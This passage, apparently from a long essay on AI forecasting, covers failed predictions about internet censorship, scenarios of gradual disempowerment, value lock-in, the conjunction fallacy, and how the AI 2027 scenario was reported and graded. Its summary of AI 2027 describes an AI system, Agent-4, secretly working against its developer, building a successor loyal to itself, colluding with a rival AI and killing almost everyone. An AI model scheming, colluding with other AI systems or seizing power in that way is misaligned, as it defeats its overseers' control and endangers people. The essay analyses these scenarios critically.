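Forecasts about governments have gone wrong in a similar way. In 1993 *Time* magazine quoted John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group: "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), another co-founder, John Perry Barlow, told governments, including China's, that their guard posts on the internet might work for a short time but would fail once digital media were everywhere. In March 2000 President Bill Clinton urged Congress to normalise trade with China and compared controlling the internet there to trying "to nail Jell-O to the wall".

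Clinton was right that internet use in China would grow. He said China would have over 20 million internet addresses by the end of 2000, and China's official registry counted 22.5 million users. By the end of 2024 it counted 1.1 billion. But the Communist Party still governs China, and in 2024 the American organisation Freedom House gave the country 9 points out of 100 for internet freedom, tied with Myanmar for the lowest score on its list. Clinton had hedged on political reform, saying that joining the World Trade Organization would not guarantee it in China, only make the choice more pressing.

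Gilmore's remark describes a real property of networks. If one connection fails, computers can send data by another. This doesn't help if every connection out of a country passes through the same few gateways, where filters can block foreign sites. Chinese regulations had required this routing since 1996. China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in 2010.

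The government also made internet companies responsible for what their users posted, so the companies employed censors of their own. Chinese services such as WeChat offered most of what people wanted from the foreign ones. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could remove them, then checked which posts disappeared. Fierce criticism of officials often stayed up, but censors removed posts that might bring crowds together, even those that supported the government. Censors could concentrate on what threatened the regime and didn't have to control everything, as the Jell-O comparison implied they would.

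The forecasters had reasoned that hundreds of millions of people would go online, that states could not censor so much communication with the tools they had, and that censorship would therefore fail. The argument holds only if the state does not develop new tools or change the network itself. China had the money, the engineers and a strong reason to do both. This was foreseeable at the time. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that the internet's freedom came from its design, which governments and companies could change.

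The forecasters also assumed that people would look for forbidden information once they could get it. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment that gave students in Beijing 18 months of free access to software for getting past internet censorship. With access alone, nearly half did not use the software, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. But when the researchers also rewarded some students for reading it for a few months, those students kept reading after the rewards stopped, and their political views changed.

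In other countries the optimists were partly right. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, compared opinion surveys from 116 countries with the spread of mobile internet between 2008 and 2017. Where it arrived, people on average came to think less of their governments, except where the state censored the internet. This supports a forecast that mobile internet will weaken confidence in government if the state does not censor it, a condition the optimists had left out.

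AI could shift the balance between citizens and censors in either direction. Citizens might use it to find and translate banned reports, and censors might use it to read every message instead of a sample. If a forecast that AI will get better at understanding text is correct, both uses become more likely.

### Missing people in AI scenarios

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes AI scenarios for a similar gap and discusses two accounts of gradual catastrophe, both from 2025. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI replaces people bit by bit in the economy, culture and government, until institutions no longer need people and stop serving them. In Kasirzadeh's, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses.

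Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that in these accounts each harm makes the next one worse and hardly anyone organises to stop it. In the past, people have often organised. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Workers who lose jobs to AI may be highly skilled and better able to organise than the English textile workers were. But AI will also create groups whose income depends on it, and Jedlička expects them to defend it.

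He also thinks countries will diverge. The European Union's labour protections might soften the loss of jobs, the Chinese state can control both the technology and what people say about it, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, describe a loss of human influence that becomes global and permanent.

Jedlička calls his alternative a "social singularity", in which society changes abruptly because people expect advanced AI, possibly before it exists. Fear of such systems might lead to laws that prevent anyone from building them, and the forecast would then be wrong because people believed it. Fisher and Severini, by contrast, think belief in transformative AI encourages companies to race. Both reactions are plausible, so knowing that people will react is not enough to forecast whether AI development will speed up or slow down.

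Jedlička's criticism shows that the gradual scenarios leave out important possibilities, but it is less convincing as a reason to think them improbable, because protests can fail. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers did not stop the machines. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could help security forces prevent a revolt, and China's use of the internet makes that argument harder to dismiss. Jedlička also concedes that he has not turned his list of social mechanisms into a method for building scenarios. Anyone using the list would still have to work out when resistance succeeds.

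### From "it will happen" to "it is good"

A forecast about values can be a prediction of what people will value or a claim about what they should value. Surveys could one day check the prediction that most people in 2050 will prefer an AI companion to a spouse. That people in 2050 should prefer one is a moral claim, which a survey could not settle even if everyone agreed with it.

Barnett and colleagues argue that the full automation of work is inevitable, and they give separate reasons for thinking it desirable. They expect material abundance, medical cures that would lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps the power to end chronic pain and shape our own emotions. These benefits would count in favour of automation even if it were avoidable.

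Inevitability still matters to the argument because if nobody can prevent full automation, the only choice is whether to have it sooner or later. With every year of delay, more people would die whom the cures would have saved. But later could still be better if people used the time to make AI safer or to decide how those without jobs would live. Barnett and colleagues say the benefits will "likely far exceed the costs", but they don't compare the costs of an early transition with those of a later one. Predicting abundance and cures also doesn't establish who would receive them.

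They also suggest that today's best experiences may one day seem like "pale shadows". Perhaps future people will agree. But a drug that makes people content with anything also makes them content with having taken it. If the technology behind the change had also shaped future people's emotions, their approval would likewise be weak evidence that the change was good.

Popper criticised a simpler version of this reasoning in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He called the view that whatever is coming is right "moral futurism". The moral futurist judges by success, as people who admire whoever holds power now do, but sides with whoever will hold power in the future. Popper found this view in Marx's theory of history, although he thought Marx himself opposed capitalism out of moral outrage at suffering.

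His main objection is that a forecast can't make the moral decision for us. Someone who is certain that a tyranny is coming can support it, resist it or help people escape, and the certainty doesn't show which is right. "We should adopt the values of the future" is itself a moral principle, and it needs a defence that doesn't rely on its future popularity.

Forecasts matter to moral decisions in other ways. Nobody has a duty to prevent what cannot be prevented, and a person who knows that a factory will close can retrain before it does. A forecast changes what people can usefully do, but they still need values to choose among the remaining options.

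### The end of history illusion

People may be poor at predicting even their own values. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, many recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. They asked some participants how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they would change in the next ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both groups were describing the same decade of life.

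At every age, people predicted they would change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered changing over the past ten. This held for personality, for preferences such as favourite music and best friends, and for values, where more than 2,700 people rated the importance of things such as success, security and tradition. Older people reported less change than younger people, but they too expected to change less than they had in the past.

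The mistake could lead people to overpay. In another part of the study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier perform now. The first group would have paid 61% more, apparently because they expected their taste to last.

The 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how much they had changed, which would weaken the comparison. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues compared the remembered changes with those measured in a study that tested the same Americans about ten years apart, and the two were similar. They had no such check for values. Harris and Busseri (2019), who followed Americans' life satisfaction over three rounds of interviews, found little support for the illusion, though life satisfaction isn't a value. Haas and Omura (2022)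 found a weaker effect in Japan than in the United States, so it may partly reflect how people in different cultures tell their life stories.

Comparing people's predicted ratings with other people's remembered changes can also suggest an illusion where there is none. Suppose a woman rates tradition at 4 out of 7 and knows that in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 3 or 5. Her best single guess is 4, which implies no change, even though she knows her rating will move by one point. Asking people how much they will change, without asking in which direction, avoids this problem. Quoidbach and colleagues did this in a follow-up on personality and still found that people predicted less change than others remembered.

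So the evidence for the illusion is fairly good for personality and weaker for values. It is a reason to doubt that people in 2050 will want what people want now, but it does not help predict what they will want instead. A society's values also change as younger generations replace older ones, which the study did not examine. According to Gallup, 27% of Americans in 1996 thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages, and 71% did in 2022. Even an accurate forecast of computing power made in 1996 would not have predicted that change.

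### Similar forecasts, different preferences

People who expect similar futures can still favour different policies. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median economist and the median member of the public both expected the richest tenth of American households to own 75% of the country's wealth in 2050, or 80% if AI progress is rapid. Their forecasts for labour force participation in 2030 differed by one percentage point. Yet 57.1% of the public and only 13.7% of economists supported a job guarantee, which would offer any adult a federally funded job with benefits and pay of at least $15 an hour.

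The economists opposed the policy even though they expected it to raise participation more than any of the other five in the survey, by one percentage point in 2030, or two if AI progress is rapid. By contrast, 62.3% of them supported more generous unemployment insurance, which they expected to have no effect on either participation or growth. Some valued the insurance as a way to keep society stable. Their support for a policy therefore depended on more than its forecast effects on participation and growth.

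The gap between the groups may reflect disagreements about facts that the survey's main forecasts did not cover, as well as differences in values. The economists may have worried about the cost of the jobs or doubted that the work would be useful, and members of the public may have expected the programme to run better. Even so, the two groups agreed about AI, growth and inequality but were far apart on policy, so nobody could have guessed from their economic forecasts alone which group wanted the job guarantee.

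### Could early choices lock values in?

All this assumes that values will stay open to change, but AI might prevent that. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve a set of values for millions of years. Human rulers die and their successors reinterpret their wishes, whereas computers can store an AI system's goals exactly, keep many copies and correct any that drift. If such systems ran the government and the army, later generations might be unable to replace them. On this view, the values of whoever controls the first very powerful AI could matter more than any later trend in opinion.

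Smaller kinds of lock-in are common. Jedlička gives the example of railway track widths. Britain set a standard width by law in 1846, and American railways, which had used more than twenty widths, moved towards a single one after the Union won the Civil War. Once tracks were laid, changing them was expensive. He suggests that early decisions about AI, such as what data to train on and which instructions a model must prioritize, could have similarly lasting effects on later systems. Some Chinese models already refuse politically sensitive questions, in keeping with Chinese rules.

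But railway tracks last for decades, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. Each new model is a chance to change the values that developers build in, but also to pass them on, particularly if AI systems help train their successors. Showing that lock-in is likely would require evidence that developers can give a system stable values, that those values survive many rounds of retraining, and that no rival with other values could overtake the system's owner. The last condition looks hard to meet when the lead changed twice in three weeks, though an AI that greatly accelerated its own improvement could meet it.

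Confucianism is one example of values that lasted a long time without AI. Chinese emperors made its teaching the basis of official education about two thousand years ago, and with interruptions it kept that position until the early twentieth century, when pressure from foreign powers helped end it. A world government run by AI would face no foreign powers, which is why the argument for permanent lock-in usually depends on a single winner. Even with a convincing argument that some set of values will become permanent, a forecaster could not say which set without knowing who controlled the system and what they wanted.

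## Why does a detailed story of the future seem likelier than it is?

For one company's values to govern the world permanently, several things would have to happen in turn. Suppose the company has to build AI that speeds up its own research, stay ahead of every rival, stop anyone from stealing the system, give it values that survive retraining, and gain so much power that nobody can replace it. Suppose also that each step has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Each step on its own looks like a good bet, but the chance of all five is much lower:

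0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The story is about twice as likely to fail as to come true. It would have an even chance if each step had a probability of about 87%.

| Chance of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

Adding detail to a story often makes it more convincing, but can't make it more probable. Every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens, so the probability of both can't exceed the probability of A alone. Judging both together to be likelier than one of them is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

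### An experiment with professional forecasters

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would occur. Both groups chose from a scale of less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

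The researchers also asked the forecasters about oil. They had run a similar test on Canadian students in April. The table gives geometric means, a kind of average that is less sensitive to a few very high answers.

| Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and a break in relations | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% fall in consumption | 0.36% |
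| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America (students) | 2.2% | California earthquake that causes a flood and drowns over 1,000 people (students) | 3.1% |

The estimate for the invasion and the break together was more than three times the estimate for the break alone. The gap was only a third of a percentage point, and no forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. But people usually see only one version of a scenario outside the study too, so someone who reads a long story about 2030 rarely has the one-line version to compare it with.

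The two estimates are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. Poland's government had imposed martial law seven months earlier. Forecasters who read only about a break in relations may not have thought of Poland. If so, the longer version reminded the others of a real danger, and 0.14% was too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but one year can't show which estimate of such a small risk was better.

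### Why a cause is so persuasive

In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude by likelihood. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. When the possibility was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. The motive makes the claim less probable, because it excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence, but it also explains the killing.

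Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. An invasion of Poland might well have led to a break in relations. That link seems strong, so people give the whole story a higher probability, even though the invasion itself was unlikely. Readers of AI scenarios can make the same mistake. They may agree that a company with fully automated research would pull far ahead of its rivals, but forget to ask how likely any company is to automate its research fully.

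Even an improbable detail can make a scenario seem likelier if it follows naturally from the rest of the plot. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review by the psychologist Katya Tentori, describes an experiment about a person with a degree in violin performance. Participants chose the most probable of three descriptions: the person is an expert mountaineer, is an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or is an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Among those who wrongly chose one of the longer descriptions, 83% chose the music lessons, although participants thought such a person was more likely to own an umbrella. The music lessons fit the violin degree, and the umbrella has nothing to do with it.

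### Do people misunderstand the question?

Most of the debate about the conjunction fallacy concerns Linda, a character invented by Tversky and Kahneman. She is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

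Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many of these people were not reasoning badly. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or credible, and an experimenter who describes Linda at length seems to want an answer that uses the description. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain "probability" to an imagined person who did not know the word. Fifteen students had broken the conjunction rule, and 12 of those gave no mathematical meaning for the word. The sample was small, and because the students explained the word after answering, some may have been justifying an answer they had reached in another way.

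Critics have suggested other misreadings. People might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or take "and" loosely, as in "friends and colleagues", which includes people who are only one of the two. Researchers have used bets to test these explanations, since someone who wants to win money has a reason to pick the likelier event. Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, found that people made the error as often when betting as when judging probability. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, worded their bets to discourage both misreadings and still found frequent errors. Tentori's review concludes that the original experiments exaggerated how common the fallacy is, but that a suitable problem can still produce it in more than half of judgements.

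Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments*, combined studies with 3,276 participants and found that paying people for correct answers reduced the error slightly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The misreadings don't explain the Istanbul result well. The forecasters answered in percentages, so they had little reason to think "probability" meant plausibility. Those who judged only the break in relations had not read about an invasion of Poland, so they had no reason to think the question excluded one.

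Asking people to count cases helps much more than paying them does. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure, though it was part of the first. Only 25% made this error when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and 11% when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster can try something similar by imagining 100 versions of 2035 and estimating how many include each step of a story.

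Counting may prevent this error only when people consider the short and long versions together. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked 1,032 people how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description, but gave each participant only one version of the question. The average answer was about 10 for bank tellers and about 19 for bank tellers and feminists. The wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which is harder to misread, gave almost the same result. But the effect did not appear for James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, for whom the average was 18 for Republicans and 15 for Republicans and artists. So the error depends on the story, and experiments with well-chosen stories can't show how often readers of AI scenarios make it.

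Slowing down may not reliably reduce these errors. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026), adults made fewer errors on questions about people's characteristics when asked to think aloud as they answered, but no fewer on questions about games of chance with poker chips.

### Imagining an outcome

A story can also raise an estimate just by making someone picture the outcome. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, run before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season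 were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict more wins. Asking some students to explain the result they had imagined made no further difference in either experiment.

Carroll thinks that people judge an event likelier when it comes to mind easily. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by the psychologist Derek Koehler, offers another account. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. This changes what information they look for and how they interpret evidence, and it leads them to neglect the alternatives. Afterwards they are more confident that it is true. If Koehler is right, a scenario could affect readers who don't believe it but follow the plot for the sake of argument.

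### Splitting an outcome into possibilities

Listing the ways something could happen is different from adding steps to a story. "A recession caused by job losses, a stock market crash or anything else" describes the same event as "a recession", so it should get the same probability. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Koehler, reports that people generally give the longer description a higher one. The theory says that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that each description has a certain amount of *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone weighs description A against its alternative B:

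judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Suppose a person gives "AI causes a recession by 2035" a support of 2 and "AI does not cause one" a support of 8. The judged probability of a recession caused by AI is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20%. Then someone mentions three ways AI could cause a recession: job losses that reduce spending, a crash in AI companies' shares, and a cyberattack on banks. If each has a support of 1.5, the total could rise as high as 4.5 and the judged probability to 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 8), or 36%, even though the person has learned nothing new about the economy. Listing ways to avoid a recession would lower the estimate again.

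Listing possibilities doesn't always inflate an estimate, because the effect depends on which ones are listed. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing typical examples made no difference and listing unusual ones lowered the estimate, which the original theory can't account for. Someone who reads about "a recession caused by a solar storm that destroys data centres, or anything else" may think mainly of strange causes and forget the ordinary ones.

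### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Organisations often write several scenarios to stop people from fixing on one future. But if imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier, imagining four outcomes could make all four seem likelier, even when only one of them can happen.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this problem among political experts. In exercises separate from the main study for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had experts work through scenarios for the future of Canada, including Quebec's secession, and for the future of Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to more than one, even though only one of those outcomes could happen.

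Tetlock called experts who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas "foxes". Foxes were the better forecasters in the main study, but the scenario exercises inflated their probability estimates more than the hedgehogs'. The exercises did little for hedgehogs, who most needed to become more open-minded, because they tended to dismiss stories that did not fit their idea. Foxes, who were already open-minded, could see how each story might come true and ended up confused.

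If someone's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%, betting on them can guarantee a loss. Suppose an expert gives three such outcomes 60%, 50% and 40%, and accordingly pays $60, $50 and $40 for three tickets, each worth $100 if its outcome happens. She has spent $150 and can win at most $100. Scaling the probabilities down until they add up to 100% gives 40%, 33% and 27%, which removes the contradiction but doesn't make the forecasts accurate. If a vivid story had inflated only one of them, scaling would wrongly reduce the other two as well.

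A higher estimate after an exercise can be justified, since a person who had never considered Quebec's secession might have had good reason to take it more seriously. The sum of the estimates shows only that some of them are too high.

### What detail is good for

Detail also reveals assumptions that are easy to miss in a one-line forecast. A forecaster who predicts that "AI will take over bookkeeping" might describe an accountancy firm that buys a system, lets it close its clients' accounts without a human check, and dismisses half its bookkeepers. That outcome depends on the firm, or somebody else, accepting liability for the system's errors. A reader who doubts that this will happen can say so, and the forecaster can look for evidence in insurance contracts and court cases.

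A detailed forecast is also easier to check. If the firm buys the system but keeps its bookkeepers, the forecaster was right about adoption and wrong about jobs. Popper similarly argued that a scientific theory that rules out more possibilities is less probable, but that people learn more from testing it. A detailed scenario can therefore be worth considering even if it is improbable, as long as nobody mistakes it for the likely future.

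Detail helps in this way only if authors say which details they stand behind. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, an episode of Reboot's podcast, Saffron Huang and her host Jessica Dai discuss AI 2027, a detailed scenario from 2025. Huang finds the story so smooth that she can't tell which claims its authors support. She suggests they might think of including events that could prove them wrong as "sticking my neck out". Dai doubts that a failed prediction would count against them, because they could reply that the general trend still held. Authors could rule out that reply by marking the events that matter most and giving each a probability in advance.

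### When multiplying gives too low a figure

People who know about the conjunction fallacy can make the opposite mistake. They split an outcome into many steps, give each a moderate probability, multiply, and conclude that the outcome is very unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. One of his examples is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself prove the forecast wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen. But the stages were not independent, because a candidate who survives the first four has shown strengths that will help in the fifth.

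Another mistake is to treat one route to an outcome as the only one. Suppose a forecaster makes both mistakes when estimating whether half of today's bookkeeping jobs will disappear by 2035. She estimates the probability of three steps separately: AI can do the work reliably (60%), the law allows it to work without a human check (50%), and most accountancy firms use it to replace staff (50%).

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

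But lawmakers are more likely to drop the human check if AI is reliable, so she should use the chance of the second step given the first, say 70%. Firms are more likely to replace staff if both earlier steps have happened, so the chance of the third step given the first two might be 80%.

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34

These figures are consistent with her first ones. The law can have a 50% chance of changing overall if the chance is 70% when AI is reliable and 20% when it is unreliable.

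The jobs could also disappear by a second route. Even if the law still requires a human check, software companies might sell bookkeeping directly to small businesses and have one person supervise hundreds of accounts. Suppose this or something like it has a 25% chance of eliminating half the jobs if the first route fails.

0.34 + 0.66 × 0.25 ≈ 0.50

The outcome now has an even chance, more than three times her first estimate. The story of the first route, in which the law changes and accountancy firms let staff go, has only a 34% chance, so she would be wrong to expect it. But it would be a mistake to dismiss the outcome because that one story is unlikely.

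Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge by scenarios tend to overrate a plan's chance of success, which follows one series of likely steps, compared with its chance of failure, which can happen in many ways that are each unlikely. Lifland similarly objected that Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk follows only one route to disaster.

But steps can also make one another less likely. If AI began replacing bookkeepers quickly, legislators might bring back the human check, which would make the later steps less likely than they seemed on their own. So to refute a long chain of estimates as a multiple-stage fallacy, a critic has to show which probability is too low or describe a route that the forecaster left out.

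## How does a scenario come to be read as a known future?

People can repeat a scenario as a prediction even when its authors presented it as one possibility among many. They may leave out its probability, the condition it depended on, or the other futures its authors considered. Two scenarios about AI and one about the climate show how this happens.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Lifland and three others. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a possible future, and took comments from more than 100 people.

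In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By March 2027 its AI can outdo the best human programmers, and by August it can outdo the best human AI researchers. China steals one of its models and stays a few months behind. In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company, and in October someone leaks the team's memo to the press. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

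In the "race" ending, the company carries on and reaches superintelligence in December 2027. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 and wins the government's trust. This successor and its Chinese counterpart secretly agree to build a joint system, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers shut down Agent-4 and build a more transparent replacement. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, humans survive and poverty disappears, but a committee of 10 to 20 people controls the AI.

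The foreword describes the story as the authors' "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". Boxes beside the text add that the forecast is much less certain after 2026, and that AI might improve up to about five times faster or slower than it does in the 2027 chapters. Of the two endings, the authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and added the other to show a more hopeful course from the same starting point. The endings reach superintelligence within four months of each other, so a reader of both still sees only fast futures.

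### Why the authors chose 2027

When Kokotajlo began work on the AI 2027 scenario, his median date for AGI was 2027. By the time it was published, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely, "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that events move that fast or faster.

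An invented forecast for the arrival of some AI milestone shows how the mode and the median can differ:

| Year | Chance of arriving in that year | Chance of arriving by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 13% | 34% |
| 2029 | 10% | 44% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% |
| Later | 48%, spread thinly over many years | |

The mode is 2027, the year with the highest chance. The median is 2030, the year in which the running total passes 50%. They differ because the milestone can't arrive much before 2027 but could arrive decades after it. Someone with these beliefs can truthfully say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that a later date has a 79% chance. The example also fits Alexander's description, because the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 21%.

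### What the press reported

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with later dates, and several newspapers and magazines reported that the authors had postponed the end of humanity. The group replied in January with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Some articles had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027, and some had compared the old mode with a new median or presented the results of Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view.

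Comparing a mode with a median can make a forecast appear to have changed when it hasn't. If a journalist took 2027 from the table above one year and 2030 the next, the article would report a three-year delay even though the forecaster had not changed any numbers. In this case, the press was right that the forecasts had moved later, but it misreported where they had started. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

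The business magazine Inc ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The headline omits the probability and the ending in which people survive. The date is also wrong, because in the race ending the killing happens in 2030.

### How much the title and the story are to blame

The title explains much of the confusion over dates, because it gives a year without showing what kind of estimate it is. The authors did not add a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 was their mode until November 2025, seven months after publication. They also concede that they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. A journalist checking whether the forecast had changed would naturally start from the year in the title.

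The narrative form is a smaller part of the problem. A story has to put its events at particular times, and it would be unreadable if every paragraph listed the alternatives. *AI 2027* discusses most of the uncertainty in separate boxes, which a reader can skip and still follow the story. Lifland and his coauthors accepted this drawback because they find most claims about the future too vague to check. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they had seen no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. A table of probabilities would probably have had fewer readers.

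Neither the title nor the form excuses the Inc headline, since anyone who read to the end would have known there were two endings. But readers who took the race ending as the authors' main expectation were close to right.

The AI Futures Project labelled its next scenario more clearly. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". But the title still contains a year, so someone who reads nothing else could conclude that the group now expects superintelligence in 2040.

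### How the forecast has done

The scenario is so specific that AI Futures Project could check its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each quantity moved with how fast the group had predicted it would. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

| | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
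| OpenAI's yearly rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors reached the 65% figure by averaging by category, so that their many predictions about computing power would not dominate. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%. The authors also graded their own predictions, though they published the figures behind the grades.

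In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The two grades are not strictly comparable, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had lagged badly. Its least accurate prediction was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. In the chapter "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research into one project, but the group found no sign that this had happened. It had based its predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, which don't determine what a government will decide or what voters will worry about.

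The August update also corrected a fault in the forecast itself, rather than a mistake by careless readers. The authors had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary notes implied that the dates did, but some of the authors had assumed they didn't. The authors now say their forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

Meanwhile the forecast dates had begun to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the acceleration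 due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The post's full title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits the condition about a slowdown while AI companies and politicians are debating one. If the forecast proves right, it will support the scenario's dates for AI research, but it will not show which ending is more likely or whether either is likely.

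### The Citrini memo

In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with the investor Alap Shah. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic collapse. In the memo, American unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 stock index is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

The collapse begins with AI that works well. Companies use it to replace office workers and write software they used to buy. The dismissed workers spend less, so other companies lose sales, cut more staff and buy more AI. AI agents also shop around on consumers' behalf and avoid card fees, which hurts delivery apps and payment companies. Software firms then default on their loans, and investors begin to doubt the mortgages of well-paid professionals who have lost their jobs.

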